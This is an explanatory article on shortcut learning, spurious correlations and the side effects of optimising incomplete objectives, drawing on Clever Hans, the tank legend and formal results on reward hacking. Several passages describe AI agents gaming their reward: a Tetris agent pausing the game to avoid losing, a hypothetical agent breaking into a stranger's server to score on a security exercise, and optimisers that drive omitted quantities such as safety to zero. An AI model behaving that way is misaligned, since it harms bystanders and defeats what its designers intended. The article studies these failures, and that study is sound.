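# Shortcut learning and its side effects in high-stakes and lethal AI systems

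## What shortcuts and side effects are

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to learn a rule that scores well on the training and test data but is not the rule the designers intended and fails when conditions change. The usual example is a program that labels photographs. If most cows in its training photographs stand on grass, the program can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Grass is a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but does not make it right. The intended features, which the designers wanted the program to use, are those of the cow itself. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks are cases of this one problem.

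A side effect is a change in the world that a system's objective neither rewards nor penalises. Shortcuts and side effects differ, but both result from how engineers train these systems. With either, a system can score well while harming someone the score doesn't account for, such as a patient or a civilian who lives near a military target.

### Training on examples and training on reward

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the word "cow". To train one on examples, engineers collect inputs with the correct answers. An algorithm goes through these examples many times, comparing each output with the correct answer and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Before training, engineers usually set aside a random part of the data as a test set, which they use to check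 the trained network on new examples.

An agent is a program that takes actions, such as moves in a game or motor commands in a robot. Agents are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions without being told the right one for each situation, the designers' reward function returns a number, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to a high number more likely.

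Training maximises a quantity called the objective. The objective is nearly always a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the designers care about. Agreement with the labels is a proxy for recognising cows, and points are a proxy for playing a game well. The algorithm works only on the proxy. If a rule about grass and a rule about cows both match the labels, the objective does not favour the rule about cows. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The program receives images and labels, but no information about what defines either kind of bird. Similarly, when the objective is a reward, any sequence of actions that earns the points counts as a success for the algorithm.

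### Clever Hans

The classic example of a shortcut is Hans, a horse in Berlin whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him to count, calculate and spell. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He answered strangers too, even when von Osten was absent, and thousands of spectators failed to spot any signal. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers cue animals, reported that it had found no tricks.

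The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation and had his co-worker Oskar Pfungst run the experiments, which Pfungst describes in *Clever Hans* (1911). Pfungst first tested Hans when nobody present knew the answer. He showed Hans numerals on cards that no person could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the numeral, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When Pfungst repeated the same problems and the questioners knew the answers, Hans got 29 right.

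So the horse depended on something in the people around him. To find out which sense was involved, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 2 of 35 tests when he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of 56 tests when he could. With an earlier, smaller pair, the observers often could not tell whether Hans was peering over the edge, and in those doubtful tests he was right 72% of the time. Anyone who counted them as blind tests would conclude that the horse needed no visual sign, and loose controls of this sort did mislead several observers.

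The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After putting a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the expected number they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, without knowing it, and Hans stopped. (Steinmann and colleagues have him reading facial expressions, but Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back and still get correct answers.)

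Pfungst settled the matter by giving Hans cues that differed from the correct answer. He asked Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and held still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. Pfungst's book reports these attempts to produce wrong answers with false signals, although some later critics have complained that he never made any.

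Pfungst also offered what he considered a probable, though unproven, explanation of how the habit arose. It assumes that von Osten taught in good faith. In his introduction to the book, Stumpf conceded that the later experiments had seemed to give new grounds for distrusting von Osten, but he judged from all the material that von Osten was probably no fraud. Von Osten rewarded correct answers with carrots. The wooden pins, counting-frame balls and many spoken words he used in the lessons kept changing, but whenever a carrot followed, his body had moved at the last tap. He believed he was rewarding arithmetic, but he was rewarding the horse for stopping at the right moment, and the horse learned to do this by watching for the movement, which was easier than calculating.

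### The tank legend

Machine learning has its own Clever Hans story, about a neural network meant to find camouflaged tanks for the US Army. In a common version, researchers train the network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classifies another 100 photographs from the same collection. The Pentagon tries the network on pictures of its own and gets results no better than chance. Somebody eventually notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

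It probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects versions of the story, found none that leads back to a report by the people who supposedly did the work. The versions also contradict one another on almost every detail. In some, the tanks were photographed on cloudy days, and in others on sunny days. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that the laboratory had developed differently. Tellers set the story in the early days of neural networks, in the 1980s or during the 1991 Gulf War. The mistake comes to light within hours in some versions and in front of an audience of officers in others.

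The earliest printed version of the story in the essay's collection is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, though a BBC documentary had broadcast a similar story the year before. The Dreyfuses call it a "legend" in the article, but Hubert Dreyfus retold it without that word in a book published the same year. Jeff Kaufman looked for the source in *Detecting Tanks* and considered a well-known collection of military images, but the 1992 article ruled it out.

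The story is based on real events, or at least resembles some. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested there that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The essay suggests that Fredkin was commenting on Kanal and Randall's work, and that others later repeated his question as fact.

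That is plausible, and the essay presents it as a guess. The link between Fredkin's talk and the Philco-Ford project is conjecture. Classified reports are unlikely to contain an admission of failure, so the lack of one is weaker evidence than it might be elsewhere. But Kanal remembered a success, and a related study from 1962 describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which would have made the supposed mistake hard to make. The essay also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail this way, because engineers now routinely standardise or vary the brightness of training images. Researchers can separately measure whether other parts of the background mislead real target-recognition software.

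### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by sorting all possible decision rules into nested sets. Their toy example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sit in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. Several rules are open to the network, and they part company under different tests. (The memorising rule in the table is an added illustration of overfitting, which means fitting the training examples without handling new ones.)

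| Rule | Fits the training data | Passes a test from the same source | Holds elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" whenever any pixel is white | No | No | No |
| Memorise each training picture | Yes | No | No |
| Go by the position of the object | Yes | Yes | No |
| Count white pixels (the moons are smaller) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Go by shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only some of all possible rules fit the training data. Only some of those also work on new pictures from the same source, and fewer still work when the pictures change. Shortcuts are the rules that work on new pictures from the same source but fail when the pictures change. For example, a plain three-layer network learned to rely on position. It did very well on new pictures laid out like the training pictures, but fell to random guessing once position no longer indicated the answer. A convolutional network, which applies the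 same small filters all over an image, could not have learned this shortcut.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Without one, the position rule and the shape rule get the same score. A high score on held-back data is the most common evidence that a system works, but it is weak evidence of which rule the system uses, because the held-back pictures come from the same source and carry the same cues. The table also depends on a human judgement, since shape is the right answer only because people expect a star to remain a star when it moves.

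Steinmann and colleagues define that judgement formally. A task maps a set of input features, F_input, to a set of target features, F_target. F_relevant is the subset of input features that the designers consider relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A function c(f_i, f_j) gives the strength of the correlation between two features, from 0 to 1. If f_i is an input feature outside F_relevant and f_j is a target feature, the correlation between them is spurious. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The strength of a correlation doesn't determine whether it is spurious, so even a cue that always accompanies the right answer, with c equal to 1, can be spurious.

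On this account, spurious correlations arise in two ways. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water. Others come from how people collect the data. If a photographer who signs his work had taken every waterbird picture, the signature would predict the label, although no such link exists in nature. Collecting more data of the same kind removes neither type of correlation. The definition also makes relevance depend on the task. If the task is to sort birds by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the shape of the bill is a distraction.

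Geirhos and colleagues identify a shortcut by where the rule fails, while Steinmann and colleagues identify it by what the model relies on, so the two definitions require different evidence. A bird classifier that relies on water, and only ever sees birds in their usual places, is using a shortcut by the second definition but may never show it by the first. Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which is a property of the model. An auditor who finds a telltale signature in a data set therefore still has to show that the model uses it. The cleanest way to do so is Pfungst's method of changing the cue while keeping the right answer the same, then checking which one the output follows.

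### Two routes to harm

A predictor only labels or forecasts, so its errors cause injury only when a person or another system, such as a doctor, a commander or a car's braking system, acts on them. Some of these errors come from shortcuts, where the predictor relies on the wrong cue. For example, a network that reads chest X-rays partly by markers of the hospital that took them can miss a pneumonia at a new hospital, and the patient is harmed if a doctor relies on that reading. Other errors have different causes, such as a blurred image or an unfamiliar object.

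An agent can do harm more directly, because it acts. Reward hacking means raising the measured objective without achieving the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues count it as shortcut learning in agents, and mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game to avoid losing. That case was harmless, but suppose an agent earns points for solving a security exercise and gets the solution by breaking into a stranger's server. It has hacked its reward, and the damage to the server is a side effect because the score doesn't count it. Side effects can also occur without reward hacking. A delivery robot that earns points per parcel may deliver every parcel correctly but scrape a row of parked cars on the way.

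These routes call for different remedies. Better test data can expose a predictor's shortcut, because its accuracy drops on cases where the cue misleads. An agent may score perfectly on every test while causing damage that the score does not measure, so someone has to decide to measure that damage too.

Economists use the term negative externality for a cost that falls on people who are not party to a decision. Suppose a household switches to a wood stove because firewood is cheaper than gas. The neighbours breathe the smoke, but neither the price of the firewood nor the household's calculation includes the harm to them, so the stove looks like a better bargain than it is. A training objective can leave out harm to other people in the same way. If the delivery robot scrapes a stranger's car, the cost is an externality, whereas damage to only its owner's car falls on someone who chose to use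 the robot and can change its objective. Harm to a bystander when someone acts on a predictor's mistake is also an externality.

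## Why training favours shortcuts

In the stars-and-moons example, the position rule and the shape rule score the same on the training objective, so the objective can't explain why the network used position. Theorists have looked for the explanation in which features a network learns first, and in what happens to the remaining features once it classifies most training examples correctly.

### Many models with the same score

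*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but may behave very differently in other settings.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, so they can't distinguish the two diseases. In the simulation, two models that fitted the same early counts predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

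Neural networks behave similarly. The same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

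In a second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of the language model BERT that rate how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the versions' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the correlation between how strongly a version associated a profession with women and the real share of women in that profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions therefore relied on a gender shortcut far more than others with nearly the same test score.

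D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best possible predictor for the training data has to use the shortcut cue. For example, a doctor's pen mark beside a mole may record a judgement that nobody could make from the photograph alone. Repeated training runs should all show the same defect if the failure is structural, whereas the defect varies from run to run if the cause is underspecification.

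Underspecification explains how a shortcut can pass the test, but not why training would favour one. Looking at how the weights change as the model learns helps show the reason.

### One step of training

Suppose every example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two inputs. The intended feature, x₁, always equals y. The cue, x₂, equals 3y in 95% of cases and −3y in the other 5%. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses data of this form.

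The model computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers +1 if f is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an example is m = y·f, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. Training minimises the average logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Under this loss, each example pushes each weight by

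y·x / (1 + eᵐ)

and a training step adds the average push, multiplied by a step size.

Both weights start at zero, so every margin is zero and 1/(1 + eᵐ) is ½ for every example. The first step therefore gives

- the intended feature a weight of ½ × 1 = 0.5
- the cue a weight of ½ × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35

each times the step size, which can be 1 here. On a typical example the margin is now 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55. On an exception it is 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55. The model is right on the 95% and wrong on every exception, even though the data contained a perfect rule from the start. That rule did receive some weight, but the cue outvotes it.

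The result depends on the cue's size as well as its reliability. If the cue has size B and points the right way with probability p, the first step gives it a weight of ½(2p − 1)B, and the exceptions come out wrong whenever (2p − 1)B² is greater than 1. With B = 3, a cue that is right only 56% of the time is enough. With B = 1, even the 95% cue contributes only 0.45 against the intended feature's 0.5, so the exceptions come out right. In a photograph, a large cue might be a background that fills far more of the picture than the bird does. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly finds that, in a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, the network learns a cue faster early in training if the cue is frequent and stronger than the intended feature.

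### How further training corrects the model

After the first step, a typical example has a large margin and pushes with a factor of about 0.01 instead of 0.5. An exception pushes with a factor of 0.97. Exceptions are rare, but together they now push about five times as hard as all the typical examples, and they push against the cue. Calculating the later steps with the same formula gives these values:

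| Steps | Weight of intended feature | Weight of cue | Margin on typical examples | Margin on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 4.26 | −3.14 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 |
| about 3,600 | 7.4 | 0.49 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

The model needs 23 steps to undo the mistake of the first one. Even then, the cue still influences the output. Its weight levels off near 0.49, where the gradients from typical examples and exceptions cancel, so its relative influence shrinks only as the intended feature's weight grows. That growth is slow because the gradients shrink as the margins rise. The cue's contribution to the output falls to a fifth of the intended feature's after about 3,600 steps, and to a tenth only after more than five million.

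Nagarajan and colleagues proved the general version for linear models. The ratio of the two contributions shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and it shrinks more slowly when the cue is more reliable. They call this failure a statistical skew. To check that it also occurs in neural networks, they took a balanced set of images and duplicated the typical ones until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Networks trained on the resulting set relied more on the cue, even though the duplication added no new pictures.

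Training that stops early only partly corrects the model's reliance on the cue. If the data contain no examples where the cue fails, training does not correct that reliance at all.

### How a model can fit the exceptions without dropping the cue

In the worked example, the only way to get an exception right is to rely more on the intended feature. Real inputs have thousands of other dimensions, which the model can use instead to fit a few exceptions.

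Data are linearly separable if some weighted sum of the inputs classifies every example correctly. On such data, very long training with logistic loss approaches the max-margin rule, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. In the worked example, that rule is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so unlimited training would make the cue irrelevant.

With real images, the max-margin rule can itself include the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the more images a linear classifier has to separate by their intended features, the larger its weights must be. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the many typical images and the intended features only for the few exceptions. They call this a geometric skew. They proved that a cue of size 1 gets a weight of at least 1 − 2√r, where r is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions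 alone divided by the size needed for all the images. If r is 0.01, the cue's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then lowers the margin by 1.6 or more, which is enough to misclassify a typical image whose margin was 1.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found the same kind of failure with a simple, perfect feature and random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with 300 inputs: a cue of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, an intended feature that was always right, and 298 inputs of random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data. Even after 50,000 passes through that data, its accuracy stayed below 40% on new data in which the cue was wrong 90% of the time.

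The model had memorised the exceptions. Each exception has its own random noise, and weights that match this noise raise the exception's margin in proportion to the number of noise columns, d. The same weights disturb the margins of other examples only in proportion to √d. With enough columns, the model can therefore fit every exception through its noise and still rely on the cue for the other examples. Once the exceptions have large enough margins, they have little further effect on the weights, and training stops correcting the model's reliance on the cue. A new exception has different noise, so the memorised patterns don't help the model classify it.

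Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the loss function. Logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, and it can be low even when margins are very large on typical examples and modest on exceptions. They proved that if a linear model in this setting has more examples than inputs and gives every example the same margin, it puts all its weight on the intended feature. They then built losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold. On a standard set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, these losses raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst) from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%.

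That gain supports their account but leaves many errors unexplained. Their theorem covers linear models with a strong cue and an intended feature that determines the label. When the input does not determine the label, as in many medical predictions, a cue can add information about the training labels, and changing the loss may not be enough to stop the model from relying on it.

### Simple rules before complex ones

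Both rules in the worked example are linear, but a bird's shape is a far more complicated function of the pixels than a blue background. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules before, or instead of, complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces needed to form the boundary between the classes. A linear feature needs only one, while a "slab" feature, along which the two classes alternate in bands, needs several.

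In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and many slab features, in which the classes alternate in bands. Each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. After training, shuffling the values of every slab feature across examples did not change the networks' accuracy, while shuffling the linear feature reduced it to chance. This held even with 249 slab features. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using the slab features, so the slab features were not too hard to learn.

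They then added noise to the linear feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy. The networks still relied on it and scored about 95% on new data, although using the slabs would have given 100%. On the training data they scored between 98% and almost 100%, so they had fitted many of the examples that the linear feature got wrong, but in a way that did not generalise. This looks like the memorisation Puli and colleagues described.

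Shah and colleagues' experiments are broader than their proof, which covers only a network with one hidden layer on a stylised data set, after a small number of training steps. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later.

One possible explanation is gradient starvation, in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term. Once the network classifies an example confidently, that example barely changes the weights, so the network learns almost nothing about the example's other features. This happens in the worked example, where the intended feature gained 0.5 in the first step and only 0.06 in the second, mostly from the exceptions.

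Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined the idea formally in *Gradient Starvation*. Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training. Starvation occurs when increasing s₁ reduces z₂*, or dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0. They proved that this happens with two weakly coupled features of different strength. The proof treats the network as so wide that its output is a linear function of its weights. This approximation leaves out the changes in internal features that occur when real networks are trained.

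Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed penalising large outputs as a remedy, and this works in Puli and colleagues' linear example too. But Puli and colleagues point out that their example breaks an assumption of the starvation theory, and they credit the penalty's success to more even margins. The remedy follows from both theories, so its success does not show which is right.

### Newer theory, and where it disagrees

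In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) removed the linear approximation and studied a network with one hidden layer. The label is +1 when two inputs differ and −1 when they match. Neither input alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them to learn this rule. A third input, the cue, agrees with the label except in a small fraction λ of cases.

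Early in training, the cue and the intended rule both grow exponentially, but the cue has a large head start. Once the cue dominates, typical examples have large margins and the intended rule almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy then approaches 100% on typical examples and 0% on exceptions. The cue therefore keeps the model from learning the rule, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn it if the cue were absent.

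The proof applies only if the share of examples that are exceptions, λ, approaches zero as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar held λ at a larger constant value in simulations, the network learned the rule and eventually classified both the exceptions and the other examples correctly. It also kept the cue, with some neurons responding to the cue and others to the rule. For a simplified single neuron, they derived that the intended rule grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.28 if 5% of examples are exceptions and about 0.014 if 0.1% are, so the cue dominates for roughly twenty times longer in the second case.

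Not all recent theory agrees that training favours shortcuts. Engineers usually compute each training step from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves that the randomness of small batches favours intended features in the long run, while steps computed from the whole data set favour shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed batches, but their proof covers only very large ones, in which the randomness nearly averages out. The two results may therefore apply to different conditions, in which case batch size matters more than the older theory allowed.

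Researchers also have not settled on what "simple" means. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, criticised earlier work for lacking a general definition of a feature and relying on partly artificial data, and offered a definition for networks with one hidden layer. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that researchers formalise the idea in different ways. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between the average inputs of each class, as in the first step of the worked example, and only later learn more intricate statistics. But it also raises the possibility that networks are actually biased towards frequent patterns, which tend to be simple in natural data. In that case, making the intended feature appear more consistently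 could matter more than making it easier to compute.

### Would more data and larger models solve it?

Many people expect larger data sets and models to remove the problem of shortcut learning. A large, varied data set contains cows on beaches as well as on grass, so a model that uses grass to identify cows makes errors that training can reduce. A large model can also represent complicated rules that a small one could not.

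In the worked example, the cue gets no weight in the first step if it is right only half the time. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that linear models do not fail on the class of easy tasks they studied once both skews are gone. More exceptions also make memorisation harder, since Puli and colleagues' failure theorem applies only when the noise columns sufficiently outnumber the exceptions.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a problem of compressing the training labels. The total length to minimise is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections for whatever the rule gets wrong. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut cue. If the cue fails on 5% of examples, it needs about 0.29 bits of correction per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter total after roughly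 3,500 examples. If the cue fails on 0.1%, this takes nearly 90,000 examples, and if the cue never fails, the intended rule never gives the shorter total. In tests on partly artificial data, networks changed features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that, in some conditions, more data leads a learner to adopt complex, unreliable cues that it would not have adopted with a smaller data set.

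Making a network larger has weaker theoretical support as a remedy. The proofs by Shah and colleagues and by LaBonte and Muthukumar cover networks much wider than the number of inputs, and these networks still rely on the shortcut cue. Shrinking the model does not reliably prevent the problem either, since the linear model of Puli and colleagues failed with fewer weights than training examples.

D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger classifier that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images. BiT scored 55.5% on the pixelated photographs and 52.0% on photographs of objects in unusual settings, compared with 19.7% and 25.9% for ResNet-50. Yet the scores of BiT copies that differed only in the randomness of their final training varied about five times as much on the unusual settings as on the ordinary test. Scale made the model more robust on average but didn't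 determine which rule a given copy would use. BiT is small and old by current standards, so we can't tell from this comparison how far the trend continues.

The proofs cover linear models, networks with one hidden layer, or networks so wide that they behave almost linearly, mostly on data with a few cleanly separated features. A large language model has many layers and learns from text whose features nobody can list. The theorems identify mechanisms that could operate in such a model, but they give no estimate of how often a shortcut would survive.

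Varied data can also fall short for reasons largely unrelated to model size. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can disadvantage a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the network. Engineers can also deliberately add exceptions only for cues they have thought of. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined training that minimises error on whichever known group has the highest error. They proved that for at least one group, if it is left out of the known groups, either ordinary training would have met the objective just as well, or the method can return a model that treats the missing group worse than ordinary training does.

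## Why optimisation damages what the objective leaves out

A side effect can occur even when an agent learns perfectly, because the fault lies in the objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and no one can list every possibility. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task.

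The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. The result can be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

Russell is right to say "often", because a system's indifference to a variable doesn't by itself change that variable. A variable left out of the objective changes only if it is connected to the objective, usually because both draw on the same time, money or space. The robot breaks a vase that stands on its shortest route, but would leave one in the next room intact. Some connections are beneficial, as when a robot that clears a corridor also makes it safer to walk through. Amodei and colleagues still expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged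 their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make those surroundings worse than better.

### A budget for speed and safety

Suppose a delivery company has a budget of 100 to divide between speed, s, and safety, c. The true value of a split is √s + √c, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The company's planning software maximises the proxy √s. The company starts with 20 spent on speed, 30 spent on safety and 50 unspent.

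| Speed s | Safety c | Unspent | Proxy √s | True value √s + √c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 4.47 | 9.95 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 8.37 | 13.84 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

While there is money left over, the proxy and the true value rise together, so anyone checking the results at this stage would conclude that the proxy works. After that, any further spending on speed takes money from safety, and the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. Moving the last unit from safety to speed adds 0.05 to the value of speed and takes 1.00 from the value of safety.

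The table assumes that the software uses the unspent money first, but its objective gives it no reason to. It could just as well start by moving the 30 units spent on safety to speed, which would raise the proxy from 4.47 to 7.07 and lower the true value from 9.95 to 7.07, with 50 units still unspent.

### When an incomplete objective is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved general results of this kind. They describe the world by L attributes and make the following assumptions:

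- The human's utility rises with every attribute.
- Every attribute uses up resources, so the human cannot have unlimited amounts of all of them.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's proxy rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy towards the highest value it can reach.

If this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise its score, so the process would not have settled.

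That need not be a disaster. In the budget example, safety ends at zero, but the true value ends at 10, a little above where it began. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. If the set of possible states worth at least u to the human is closed and bounded for every u, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. Loosely, the condition on the set means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

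Replacing the square roots in the budget example with natural logarithms makes the loss unlimited, because the logarithm of c falls without bound as c approaches zero. The true value starts at 6.40, peaks on this path at 7.65 when the money runs out, and drops to 4.60 when one unit of safety is left. It is about zero when a hundredth of a unit is left, and it keeps falling. The harm from an incomplete objective therefore depends heavily on how bad the omitted quantity can get.

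Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe which attributes designers are likely to omit. In their example, a system ranks posts for users, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers choose revenue and engagement quality for the proxy. In the simulation, overall utility rose, levelled off and then fell. It also eventually fell when the proxy used any other pair of attributes.

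The theorem assumes endless optimisation and a fixed proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions helps. If the robot has to hold every omitted attribute constant, gains in a suitable proxy are real gains. In the budget example, it would stop at a split of 70 and 30, which is worth 13.84, close to the 14.14 of the best split, 50 and 50. However, it is difficult to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

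Alternatively, the human can update the proxy at regular intervals so that it always contains the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the human to react and does not waste resources, for example by cutting safety while there is still money to spend. If the robot might waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

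### When a proxy can be hacked

These results depend on competition for resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy can be safe to optimise in any environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

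J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The budget splits of 70/30 and 100/0 are such a pair. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

A proxy that leaves something out is not always hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, it never scores one set of cleaned rooms above another that the owner prefers. If it counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two.

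But the safe case depends on the robot never acting at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans any other room, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The proxy, which counts only the attic and bedroom, scores the first policy higher, at 0.5 to 0.4. The proxy is hackable because the second policy has the higher true value, at 1.4 to 0.5.

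The main negative result of Skalse and colleagues is that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. An agent that randomises can reach every average value between two outcomes, so if neither function is constant and they weigh outcomes differently, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The result also holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and for the set of nearly deterministic ones.

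Limiting a system to a finite list of policies can prevent reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues presented a theorem that, for any such list, there is always a proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by placing a stricter condition on the list.

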